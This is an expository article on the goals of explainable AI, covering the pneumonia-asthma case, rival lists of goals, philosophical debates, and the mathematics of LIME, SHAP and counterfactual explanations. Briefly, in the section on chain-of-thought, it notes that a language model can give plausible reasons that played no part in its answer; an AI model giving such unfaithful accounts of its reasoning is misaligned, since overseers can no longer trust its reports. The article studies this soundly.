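# The four goals of explainable AI: aligned goals, justified predictions, generalisability and new information

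## What explainable AI is, and its four goals

Explainable AI, often called interpretability in the literature, is a field of research that tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people. Some researchers build models that a person can follow unaided. Others develop ways to explain models that nobody can follow, or run experiments to test whether the explanations help anyone. Demand for explainable AI comes from doctors, banks, regulators, scientists and the companies that build AI systems.

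Early AI programs had less need of explainable AI. MYCIN, a research prototype from the early 1970s, diagnosed bloodstream infections using handwritten rules, and it could list the rules behind any diagnosis. In machine learning, people don't write the rules, so there is no such list to consult.

People want explanations of AI models for different purposes. Published lists of these purposes vary, but four recur: to check that a model's goal is the one its makers intended, to justify its individual predictions, to support the claim that it will work on new data, and to give the person who oversees it new information.

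### How a model learns from examples

A machine-learning model is a program that turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers, and training is the process that sets those numbers. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), for example, uses the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Each record contains 46 features, such as age, blood pressure and signs on a chest X-ray, and a label for whether the patient died, as 10.86 per cent did. A training algorithm goes through the records, compares the model's estimate of each patient's risk with what happened, and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The quantity that the algorithm improves, here the error on labelled examples, is called the training objective. If the objective leaves out something doctors care about, training does not adjust the model for it.

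A model could do well on its training records by memorising them, so researchers keep some records back as a test set. Caruana and colleagues trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. Good performance on data not used in training is called generalisation. The usual test set is a fairly easy test of it because, as Lipton points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), people typically make one by splitting a single collection of examples at random. Any peculiarities of the hospitals or the period then appear in both the training and test sets. Data from another source, place or time provide a harder test.

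Many of the most capable models are neural networks, which pass the input through layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is an adjustable number called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first layers of an image network might learn to detect edges and the deeper ones to combine edges into faces, without any programmer specifying either. The general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots learn the same way from billions or trillions of examples.

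People call such a model a black box. The term can mislead, because the developers can see every weight. Outsiders often cannot, but secrecy is a separate obstacle. Even the developers cannot interpret the weights, because no single weight stands for a concept such as asthma or politeness. The network's activations, the numbers it produces as it runs, are hardly easier to interpret. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, describes them as long lists of numbers that researchers cannot easily decode. The front page of Anthropic's interpretability research, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, says of modern language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

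### Transparent models and post hoc explanations

One response is to avoid black boxes and use a transparent model, which is simple enough for a person to follow directly, such as a short list of rules. In the strictest sense that Lipton considers, a person should be able to take the input and work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. By that standard, a model's size matters more than its type, and a very long rule list can be harder to follow than a small neural network. Each part of the model also needs to be meaningful on its own. A weight attached to "asthma" is readable because asthma is a familiar concept, unlike a single pixel of a photograph. Even readable weights can be misleading. In Lipton's example, the association between flu risk and vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and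 weak immunity.

The alternative is to train whatever model works best and explain it afterwards. A separate method then produces a post hoc explanation, an account of the trained model's behaviour. The main appeal is that the model does not have to change, so it loses no accuracy. But because the explanation is separate from the model, it may not match what the model does. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what drove the output. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025), a survey of explanation for language models, stresses that faithfulness is separate from whether the explanation is convincing, or even correct in content.

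Feature attribution is a common kind of post hoc explanation. It scores each input, such as a loan applicant's income or late payments, by how much it contributed to a prediction. For images, the scores form a saliency map, which highlights the regions that most influenced the output. Lipton cautions that a saliency map applies only to the exact image it was made for, and that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map.

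A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the prediction. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if her debts had been 2,000 euros lower. Explanation by example shows the past cases that the model represents as most similar to the current one, so a doctor can see which earlier tumours a new "malignant" prediction is based on.

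Other researchers search the network's activations for patterns that match concepts a person can name. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each long list of activations as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Ideally, each entry (confusingly, also called a "feature") corresponds to one recognisable idea. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) applies the technique to Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model, and reports entries that respond to the same idea in several languages and in images. Manipulating the entries also steered the model's output, which is some evidence that they play a part in producing it.

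In practice the work is laborious. Anthropic's researchers typically start from a transcript in which a model behaved worryingly and look for the entries that were active in it. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of activations to interpret, many of which are "boring" and concern syntax. *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a newer method that turns activations directly into text.

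A language model can also be asked to give reasons for its answer, and many current models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. These reasons are easy to read, but a model that has learned from human writing can produce a plausible reason even if that reason played no part in the answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing whether an explanation is faithful by checking whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs.

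### The four goals

The goal of aligned goals is that a model does what its makers intended, not only what training rewarded. A model's goal here means whatever its outputs in fact serve, and doesn't imply that the model wants anything. Lipton finds a mismatch between intended and trained goals throughout the literature on interpretability. He notes that a hiring algorithm should serve productivity, ethics and legality at once, but training cannot directly optimise the last two. Developers check for this mismatch before release, and so do the experts who will have to work with the model. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) cites interviews in which clinicians wanted to see the features behind a prediction so that they could check whether those features were appropriate. They were wary of shortcuts, which are patterns that predict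 the answer in the training data but are not what the task is about. An explanation succeeds here if it helps people catch a wrong goal that the test score did not reveal. It should also not make sound models look faulty, since a method that flags every model is useless.

The goal of justified predictions is narrower, and concerns whether someone faced with a single output has good reason to act on it. Zerilli writes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most research in the field serves this goal. *Goals of Interpretability*, a textbook chapter, describes officials who receive a forecast of unusually low water supply. They may have to issue drought plans based on the forecast, and first want to see why the model produced it. Someone whose loan application a bank has refused also wants the reasons, so that she can contest them.

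The causes of a prediction are different from the reasons that would justify it. If a model refuses an applicant because of her postcode, a faithful explanation identifies the postcode as the cause but does not justify the refusal.

The criterion for success depends on a person's role. For supervisors, who oversee a model or use its output and are responsible for the result, success means relying on the model appropriately, by accepting its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For people affected by the model's decisions, Lipton suggests that an explanation must make claims that someone could show to be false, and that there must be a way to change the decision if they are.

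Generalisability matters most to people who are about to use a model. A hospital that buys a model built elsewhere needs to know whether it will work on its own patients, and whether it will keep working over time. An explanation might help by showing what the model relies on, so that the hospital can guess whether those factors will remain reliable. Lipton gives an example from credit scoring of a factor that can become unreliable. A borrower can improve her debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which raises her score without changing her ability to repay.

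An explanation would meet the goal of generalisability if someone could use it to predict where the model will work and where it will fail, and tests on outside data confirmed the prediction. The obvious alternative is to test the model on outside data directly, without an explanation. The health-care survey stresses that a model can have properties of this kind without being explainable. Explanations are most useful where the outside data do not exist yet.

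The last goal is new information. Lipton compares the supervisor to a doctoral student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper. The name of a conference answers the question, but it gives her little to combine with what she already knows. Scientists also want more than the bare answer. In an example from *Goals of Interpretability*, a team that predicts almond yields from fertiliser use wants to know what the fertiliser does. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), a set of interviews with industry practitioners, every participant from health care and finance said that without an explanation a person can neither reconsider a decision nor learn from the model. To meet this goal, the supervisor should learn something true that she did not know before, and it should hold up when checked by other means, because a model learns correlations rather than causes.

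### The pneumonia model

One much-cited case involves all four goals. In the mid-1990s, a project called Cost-Effective HealthCare set out to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. The project also tried a less accurate program that learned explicit, readable rules. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that this program learned the surprising rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

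Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor, but when the researchers showed them the rule, they said the pattern was probably real. Hospitals tended to admit asthmatic patients at once, often straight to intensive care, and people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner. The care worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

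Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to the data with a newer kind of transparent model. Each feature has a graph that converts the patient's value into points that raise or lower the predicted risk. Ten further graphs do the same for pairs of features, such as age and cancer, and the total gives the risk. The model was readable without losing accuracy. It scored 0.857, against 0.846 for random forests, a standard opaque method, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. The graph for asthma showed that it again lowered the predicted risk.

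The model's goal differed from the project's. Training rewarded the model for predicting deaths under the care that patients received, whereas the project wanted to know who needed that care. The two questions have similar answers for many patients, but opposite answers for asthmatics. Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for future claims could use the model unchanged, including what it learned about asthma, so the fault lies in the mismatch between model and purpose. Accuracy does not reveal this mismatch. In his later slides, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), he notes that learning the asthma pattern improves a model's score on the test set, which suggests that a corrected model would score slightly worse.

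An expert can easily correct the transparent model by setting the asthma graph to zero or redrawing it so that asthma adds points. Caruana advises against deleting asthma from the data before training, probably because the features overlap. If the model is retrained without asthma, the graphs of the other features shift, and part of the pattern can survive in them, where nobody would look for it.

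If the model gives a low score to a woman with asthma and a doctor asks why, the graph faithfully shows that asthma took points off. That is no reason to send her home, because her low risk depends on treatment she would not get there. The same paper's second case study predicts return to hospital within 30 days. The model gave one patient a probability of 0.93, and the largest contributions came from 40 hospital visits in all and 19 inpatient stays in the past year. A doctor can check those facts and recognise them as grounds for concern. Both explanations are equally faithful to the model, but it takes medical knowledge to see that only the second is a justification.

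Ordinary testing would not have exposed the weakness in generalisation either, since the test patients had received the same sort of care as those in the training data. Lipton argues that if hospitals used the model to decide whom to admit, asthmatics would get less aggressive treatment and the low death rate the model had learned would disappear. Nobody ran that trial, so the failure is an inference, but it is hard to see what would prevent it. *Goals of Interpretability* classes the pattern as a shortcut that arose because the model had no features about later treatment, information that does not exist at the moment of admission.

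Doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and that hospitals treat these patients accordingly. The new information was that this treatment worked well enough to push their deaths below the average. The newer model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause but leave it to further investigation. Predicted risk jumps at about age 67, perhaps because people of that generation had just retired and changed insurance, or perhaps for no real reason. Another finding was that the records contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered every normal rate as zero. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the graphs as causal and say they raise questions that need other data to answer.

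Transparent models exposed all of this, and no one looked inside the neural network. The researchers felt certain that it had also learned the asthma rule, since it was trained on the same data, and they could have fixed that fault. They set the network aside because they could not tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women had also received aggressive care, for example, the network might have learned to recommend sending them home. The project instead used logistic regression, a simpler and less accurate method whose weights people could read and change. Even the readable rules had given only a partial view. The program that found the asthma rule had produced no rule about chest pain, and that pattern went unnoticed until the newer model revealed it some twenty years later.

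## How published lists of goals compare, and what they assume

Researchers who propose a new way of explaining models rarely say which goal it serves. The textbook that contains *Goals of Interpretability* had no chapter on the subject until its third edition, an omission its author acknowledges in a footnote. Several people have compiled lists by surveying the literature and sorting the motives they found, but their categories differ.

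### The main lists

Lipton lists five goals: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decision-making. Transferability and informativeness are his terms for generalisability and new information. Adadi and Berrada's survey *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2018) gives four reasons for wanting explanations: to justify, to control, to improve and to discover. *Goals of Interpretability* follows their list but includes control under improvement, because control meant finding errors, which leaves three reasons.

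Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) reviewed about 400 publications in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* and identified nine goals. Philosophers have proposed shorter lists. One gives three reasons for explaining models: to audit them for unfairness, to validate that they work for the right reasons, and to discover something about the world. Writing about medical models in *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote gives only two purposes: making sure that a model generalises, and helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together.

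The table below sorts the entries in four of these lists by the four goals. This took some judgement, because some entries are broad enough to fit more than one row.

| | Lipton | Adadi and Berrada | Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | *Goals of Interpretability* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned goals | trust (in one sense), fair and ethical decisions | control, improve | trustworthiness, fairness | improve |
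| Justified predictions | fair and ethical decisions | justify | fairness (in part) | justify |
| Generalisability | transferability | improve (in part) | transferability, confidence | improve (in part) |
| New information | informativeness, causality | discover | informativeness, causality | discover |
| None of the four | trust as a feeling of ease | none | accessibility, interactivity, privacy awareness | none |

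New information is the only goal with its own entry in every column. Generalisability has one in two columns. No column lists aligned goals under that name, but the idea appears as error-finding, fairness, or one of the meanings of trust. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, for example, define trustworthiness as confidence that a model will act as intended.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also recorded which papers appeal to which goal. They list 111 papers under informativeness, 50 under transferability, 14 under fairness, nine under trustworthiness and seven under causality. The informativeness count probably overstates how many papers pursue new information, because it includes papers that extract readable rules from a network to show what the network does internally. Someone can learn a lot about a network that way without learning anything about the subject of its predictions, such as pneumonia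 or loans. Transferability is also a broad category, since it includes papers whose aim was to improve a model's performance. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues remark that there is almost no full agreement among the papers on what an explainable model should achieve.

Trust is the most conspicuous omission from the four goals. Lipton shows why it makes a poor goal. If trust is confidence that a model performs well, an accurate model warrants it without an explanation. If it is confidence that the model will serve people's real objectives, it is the same as the goal of aligned goals. Trust could also mean willingness to hand over control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong. Relying on a model that errs only where people also err does no extra harm, but a model that fails on cases people find easy still needs a supervisor. Justified predictions serve a similar purpose. The remaining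 sense of trust is a feeling of ease, which a false explanation can produce as well as a true one.

Fairness similarly divides between aligned goals and justified predictions. If an employer wants fair hiring and its model discriminates, the model has the wrong goal. An applicant who suspects discrimination wants to know the reasons for the decision in her own case. Privacy does not fit naturally under any of the four goals, and only one paper in the count by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cites it as a goal. An explanation may expose personal data that a model has stored, which helps auditors but also intruders. Accessibility and interactivity are about letting non-experts help build and adjust models.

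No list is canonical, then, and the four goals do not descend from any one of them.

### Is there one reason behind all four?

Lipton thinks the various demands have a common source. The usual measures of performance need only a model's predictions and the true answers. If people still ask for an explanation, they must want something they cannot get from predictions and answers. He concludes that the demand arises when the formal training objective, predictive performance on a test set, does not reflect the real consequences of using the model.

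This fits aligned goals almost by definition. It fits generalisability nearly as well, because future conditions may differ from the randomly chosen test set used to represent them. In product recommendation, for example, new products appear and preferences shift daily.

New information fits less well. Lipton is right that training reduces error while the real purpose is to inform someone, but this gap is of a different kind. Even if a model predicted almond yields without error in every orchard, growers would still want to know what the fertiliser does.

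The goal of justified predictions fits worst, because a customer could need an explanation even if a bank's objective captured profit, law and fairness exactly. *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Buchholz, 2022) gives the example of Anne, who believes the bank refused her a loan because she earns too little. The real reason is that her application contained transposed digits in her salary. The objective and the model may both be fine, but Anne has to know the reason for the refusal to find the mistake.

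The claim could still hold if Anne's need counts as one of the real-world costs. Lipton allows this when he says, more loosely, that explanations serve objectives people consider important but struggle to model formally. The claim then covers all four goals, but it gives a developer very little idea of what an explanation should contain.

### The step from "explainable" to trust

Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, object to a pattern of argument that they find throughout the literature but seldom see spelled out. In this pattern, a model lacks some capability, such as being explainable, and an algorithm supplies it, which then leads to a goal, often trust. They reconstruct the unstated steps between explainability and trust roughly as follows: the people who use the model can explain it, they offer the explanation to those affected to justify the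 decision, and those affected find it convincing and so trust the model.

An explanation does not guarantee trust. A bank clerk may understand exactly why the model refused an applicant and still fail to convince her, and if the reason was bad, she should not be convinced. An explanation is not necessary for trust either, because people also trust systems because of their past performance or the reputation of whoever promotes them.

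To work out what explanation algorithms can really do, Renftle and colleagues imagine Alice, a curious user whose spam filter has just flagged an email. They give her seven questions:

- Why did the filter classify this email as spam?
- How does the filter distinguish spam from other email?
- What distinguishes the two (which they read as a question about the labelled emails in the training data)?
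- How does the filter work?
- Does it work like the filter she had before?
- Why does it disagree with her about this email?
- What, in general, makes an email spam?

They then reject all but one of these questions. What makes an email spam in general is a question about the world, whereas explanation algorithms describe models. In their view, why the filter flagged this email and how it works depend on how its developers gathered data and trained it. Feature attribution leaves this out, since anyone can compute the scores without knowing where the model came from. Comparing the filter with her old one or with her own judgement gives a trivial answer, because complex models rarely work alike. The question about the training data either needs no explanation algorithm or comes down to the question they keep, which is how the filter itself distinguishes spam.

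They restate the remaining item, how the filter tells emails apart, as the general question of how to represent a model as "a simple function that uses interpreted attributes". An interpreted attribute is one that people can understand and discuss, such as the sender's domain or the presence of a word.

Even this question may have no good answer. The simple function has to approximate the complicated one, and simpler functions generally do so less closely. It also has to translate the quantities the model uses into terms people know. This is trivial if the filter relies on a single digit that is 1 whenever the email contains "money". If it relies on a computed quantity that happens to correlate with the word "money", somebody has to discover the connection. If the quantity doesn't correspond to anything people have a word for, it can't be translated.

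Renftle and colleagues dismiss rather quickly the question Alice would most naturally ask, which is why the filter flagged the email. They mention that a counterfactual, such as a few changed words that would have let the email through, is one way to answer it. They can rule the question out only by taking "why" as a request for the model's history. Their main point still holds, because a simple function in familiar terms describes a model, and each of the four goals needs more than that. Detecting a wrong goal requires knowing what the makers intended, and judging a prediction requires knowing what counts as a good reason. Claims about new data, or about the world, need evidence from outside the model. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) makes the same distinction. She writes that "explanation" in this field means an understanding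 of how a model works, not how the world works, and she considers the term misleading.

### Reaching the same ends without explanations

Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people can achieve most of what they want from interpretability by other means. Buijsman (2023) examines her argument one goal at a time in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*

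One goal is justified belief in a model's outputs. Krishnan appeals to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't explain how that process works. If so, thorough testing would be enough to justify believing a model's outputs. Buijsman replies that a generally reliable model can still fail in unusual cases. Statistical tools can identify those cases, but they don't show which ones the model handles sensibly and which it gets wildly wrong. Knowing the model's reasons might show this to someone who knows enough about the subject.

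To address discrimination, Krishnan recommends measuring outcomes, examining the training data and testing with synthetic data. Buijsman largely agrees, though he doubts these measures will catch every problem in practice. Krishnan also accepts a role for explanations here, calling interpretability "one tool among many".

Krishnan and Buijsman differ more over what to do when a doctor and a model disagree. Krishnan proposes finding out which indicators each of them relies on. If the indicators differ, the two are independent sources, and agreement between them should count for more. Buijsman objects that a doctor and a model can use the same indicators but weigh them differently, and then we would want to know whose weighing is better. Another difficulty is that the field already calls part of Krishnan's alternative to explanation "explanation". She would find the indicators by testing which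 features the model tracks, without following its internal steps, and feature attributions and counterfactuals do much the same.

Krishnan concedes that explanations may be needed for scientific discovery and perhaps for public acceptance. Her argument is therefore strongest against justified predictions and the part of aligned goals that concerns fairness, and it barely applies to new information.

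Buijsman also responds to four other sceptics, including Robbins and London. Robbins argues that an explanation helps only people who already know which considerations are acceptable, and that they could write those considerations down as rules instead of using machine learning. But people can recognise a cat, or a bad driver, without being able to state the rules they use. London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, so evidence of benefit seems to be enough in medicine. Buijsman answers that the doctors could still explain why they prescribed it, because it had worked for similar patients. This may concede more than he intends, since a doctor could give the same kind of reason for following a well-tested model.

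Durán and Jongsma see a regress, because if a second program explains the first, people also need grounds for believing the second. Buijsman thinks the regress can stop because some explanations can be checked directly. For example, one can check a counterfactual by changing the input and running the model again. He is almost as confident about saliency maps, though this is a question for experiments. He gives no positive argument that any particular use of AI requires explanations, and he suspects that whether people catch more mistakes when they know a model's reasons is partly an empirical question.

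### Proximate and ultimate aims

Buchholz's general account treats explanations as means to an end. Every explanation has a topic (what it explains), a stakeholder (who receives it) and an instrument (the method that produces it), and people should adopt an instrument if and only if it furthers the end that the topic and stakeholder define. He illustrates this with LIME, a widely used attribution method that approximates a model near a single prediction and suits people who operate the model or act on its output. Counterfactual explanations are better suited to people affected by a decision. A loan applicant who asks why the bank refused her has little use for an account of the network's internals, although she might want one if she were interested in machine learning. Judging whether a method is suitable therefore requires specifying the end in enough detail, which Buchholz thinks the field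 has largely neglected to do.

Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning’s Black Box Explanation Problems*, replies that explaining some topic to some stakeholder is only a proximate aim. He borrows the term from the biologist Ernst Mayr, who said that a warbler migrates on a given day because cold air has arrived (the proximate cause), but ultimately because it would lack food in winter. Boge says the ultimate aim of an explanation depends on the setting in which people use the model and may have nothing to do with explanation.

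Boge's medical example comes from a conference where the audience had to choose between a human and a robot surgeon for a cancer operation. The risk of dying was 15 per cent with the human and 2 per cent with the robot, but nobody knew how the robot worked and the patient could ask no questions. All but one chose the human. If explanations made patients willing to accept the robot, the ultimate purpose of those explanations would be to save lives. In a hiring case, where a program ranks a Black woman last, the ultimate aim is accountability, because a manager who can see what drove the ranking can bear responsibility for acting on it. In science, he argues, the ultimate aim is to understand the phenomenon, and the model is only a step towards that.

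Buchholz's and Boge's accounts are closer than they sound, because Buchholz extends his formula to include a further goal that the explanation serves. Boge's examples also show that faithfulness matters more for some ultimate aims than for others, though he doesn't discuss this. A soothing but false explanation might get patients to accept the safer robot as readily as a true one would, though their consent would hardly be informed. A false explanation would be useless in the hiring case, because a manager cannot fairly answer for a decision if the real reasons for it have been hidden from him.

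### Why a cause is not yet a justification

Critics and defenders of explainable AI both rely on the distinction between the causes of a prediction and the reasons that would justify it. Zerilli explains it with a chess program. Someone who says that the program moved its knight because that move ranked highest has given a reason, but only a good chess player can tell whether it is a good reason. Explanations of this kind let people with the relevant knowledge assess a decision, but do not justify it by themselves.

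Zerilli's clearest case is an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. LIME identified the snow as the cause of the classifications. The people looking at this result judged it a bad reason because they knew that snow is not part of what makes an animal a wolf.

Sometimes nobody knows enough to judge whether a model's reason for a prediction is a good one. With the pneumonia model, doctors could point to prompt treatment as the hidden factor behind the asthma pattern. Other strange correlations have no known explanation, and even a full account of the model shows a reviewer only that its predictions rely on them. Zerilli thinks it would be rash to reject such a finding merely because it is counterintuitive.

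The cause of a decision still matters for justification. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, notes that people are owed the moral reasons for how others treat them, and that those reasons must be true of the actual decision. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because her income was too low, when the cause was something else, it has not explained the refusal, even if her income would have justified it.

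Zerilli thinks a reviewer needs to know rather little about what caused a decision. When a council bans tall buildings, people want to know the two or three considerations that weighed with the majority, not what happened in the councillors' brains. He sees no reason to demand more of a machine in the same role. He requires an explanation to be brief and to let people reliably predict what the system will do. Even a complex system can have such an explanation. He cites a tool that uses 137 variables to predict reoffending. Researchers could predict its output from little more than an offender's age and number of previous convictions.

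This standard is more permissive than Fleisher's. Zerilli considers a tool that never receives data on race but uses age and criminal history, which both correlate with it. He grants that an explanation citing race is somewhat misleading but finds it valuable as long as it predicts the tool's scores. That seems right for an auditor looking for unequal outcomes, but a prisoner who relied on it to contest his own score would waste his appeal on a variable the tool did not use. Zerilli also limits his argument to supervised models, which he considers too simple to have ulterior motives. That assumption is harder to make about a language model that generates explanations of its own outputs.

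### Simplified explanations as idealisations

Critics of post hoc methods, Rudin among them, doubt that a simplified account of a complicated model explains it at all. Babic and colleagues (2021) call the apparent advantage of such explanations "fool's gold", because they leave people with a false impression of understanding. Fleisher calls this the rationalisation objection and states it as an argument:

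1. The explanation is a model that computes a different function from the original.
2. It is imperfectly faithful, so its predictions sometimes differ from the original's.
3. An explanation with both of these defects probably gives no significant degree of understanding.
4. Therefore these explanations give no significant degree of understanding.

His test case is LIME. To explain why a loan was refused, LIME makes many altered copies of the application, with different salaries or debts, and runs the original model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the results, with one weight per feature, giving the most importance to the copies most like the real application. The weights serve as the explanation. The first premise is true because a deep neural network is not a linear formula. The second must also be true, because if a readable formula reproduced the network perfectly, the bank could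 use the formula and discard the network.

Fleisher rejects the third premise because many scientific models have both defects. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its amount and temperature. It falsely assumes that the molecules do not interact. The van der Waals equation adds terms for the interactions and is more accurate over a wider range, yet students who learn the simpler law still come to understand gases better. Biologists use an even less realistic model to explain why vampire bats share food with unsuccessful hunters. It assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which removes complications so that biologists can see how returning favours benefits the bats in the long run. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations.

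A mere mistake can also be simple, so Fleisher looks for signs that a falsehood is useful. LIME's formula is simple enough to work through by hand. LIME also greys out parts of an image, which marks them as making no important difference, much as the ideal gas law sets interactions between molecules to zero. And it considers only small changes to the input, which keeps the focus on what an applicant could plausibly alter. None of these signs is conclusive, and Fleisher also wants ordinary evidence that the simplified model predicts well.

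The comparison with the gas law is most helpful for the standard it sets. Physicists know fairly well when the law breaks down. Someone who receives a LIME explanation usually does not know this about the formula behind it, although researchers can learn some of it by running the original model on more inputs. The value of an idealisation also depends on the question. An explanation that ignores large changes to the input may be sensible for an applicant who wants to know what to do differently, but it leaves out something important for a hospital that wants to know how a model will behave on patients quite unlike those in its training data. The defence therefore gives less support to using explanations as evidence of generalisability.

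Fleisher claims only to have removed an objection in principle. He acknowledges that current methods may often fall short, and that LIME and SHAP, two popular attribution methods, can rank different features as most important for the same classification. Two idealisations may legitimately differ because they pick out different patterns in the same system, but an applicant with two conflicting lists of reasons still has to decide which to act on.

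## What mathematics says explanations can guarantee

LIME and SHAP can rank an applicant's features differently even when both are calculated correctly, because they solve different mathematical problems. The problem a method solves determines what a supervisor can conclude from its scores. Researchers have proved that the scores do not support some conclusions. For some very small networks, they have also used an understanding of the network's mechanism to prove how accurate it is.

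### The formulas behind three common methods

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define a LIME explanation as the solution of a minimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here *x* is the input, *f* is the black-box model, and *g* is a candidate explanation from a family *G* of readable models, usually linear formulas. "Argmin" means the *g* that makes the bracket as small as possible. *L* measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x*, and Ω penalises complexity. In the standard version, Ω is zero for a formula with at most *K* features and infinite for one with more.

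To calculate *L*, LIME adds up the weighted squared errors of *g* on its altered copies of the input:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Each *z* is an altered copy of the original, and *z′* represents that copy as a list of ones and zeros showing which readable components, such as words or image patches, are still present. The difference *f(z)* − *g(z′)* is the explanation's error on that copy. The weight πₓ(z) is close to 1 for copies that closely resemble the original and shrinks as the distance *D* grows, at a rate controlled by the width σ.

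The explanation can change with the choice of *D*, σ, *K* and the readable components. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly non-linear even close to *x*, there may be no faithful linear formula. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user. The components can also be unsuitable. For example, no list of image patches can express why a model labels sepia photographs "retro". *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that LIME explanations are themselves uncertain because they are based on a sample of neighbouring inputs.

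SHAP takes its formula from game theory. In the early 1950s Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players, and SHAP treats the features as players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give each feature *i* the score

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

*F* is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out feature *i*. |S| is the number of features in the group. The value *v(S)* is the model's expected output when only the features in *S* are known, so the second bracket is the change from also learning feature *i*. The exclamation marks are factorials (3! is 3 × 2 × 1). The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average change in the model's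 expected output from learning that feature, taken over every order in which the features could be learned.

In an invented example, a model predicts a patient's risk of death from her age and her asthma. The expected risk is 10 per cent if neither feature is known, 16 per cent if only her age is known, 8 per cent if only her asthma is known, and 12 per cent if both are known.

| Order | Change from age | Change from asthma |
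|---|---|---|
| Age, then asthma | 10 to 16: +6 | 16 to 12: −4 |
| Asthma, then age | 8 to 12: +4 | 10 to 8: −2 |
| Average | +5 | −3 |

Age contributes +5 points and asthma −3. Together they make up the 2 points between the starting average and her prediction.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values have three properties. The scores add up to the prediction, an absent feature scores zero, and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its score doesn't fall. They also show that LIME is closely related, since its regression yields Shapley values if particular weights replace its usual closeness weights.

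The uniqueness theorem applies only once someone has decided what *v(S)* should be. Calculating the scores exactly also requires a value for every group of features. The 46 features in the pneumonia records form about 70 trillion groups, so the SHAP software estimates the scores from samples. A common shortcut is to assume that the features are independent, which medical measurements rarely are.

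The −3 in the example is a useful warning that the model's goals may be misaligned, but only to someone who knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A doctor who has to justify a decision about this patient learns why the model put the risk at 12 per cent instead of 10, but not whether 12 per cent is correct or low enough to send the patient home.

The scores don't measure how well the model would perform at another hospital. They might change there even with the same model, because an older group of patients would probably raise the starting average and leave less for age to add. The −3 gives new information about how asthma changes the model's expected estimate, not about how asthma affects the body. The average also doesn't show that asthma lowered the estimate by 2 points without age and by 4 with it. The difference could arise because the model combines the two features in some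 way, or because asthma is more common at some ages in the data.

Counterfactual explanations avoid dividing up credit. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, look for an altered input *x′* that solves

argmin over x′, max over λ, of [ λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

Here *y′* is the output the person would like, such as an approved loan. The squared term measures the gap between that output and what the model returns for *x′*, and *d(x, x′)* is the size of the change to the input. λ sets how much the gap counts. In practice, the search raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to *y′*.

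Everything then depends on how one measures the size of a change. Wachter and colleagues recommend

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where *k* runs over the features and MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of feature *k* from its median in the data. Dividing by it makes a change count as small if the feature varies a lot anyway. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squares, also tends to give answers that alter only one or two features.

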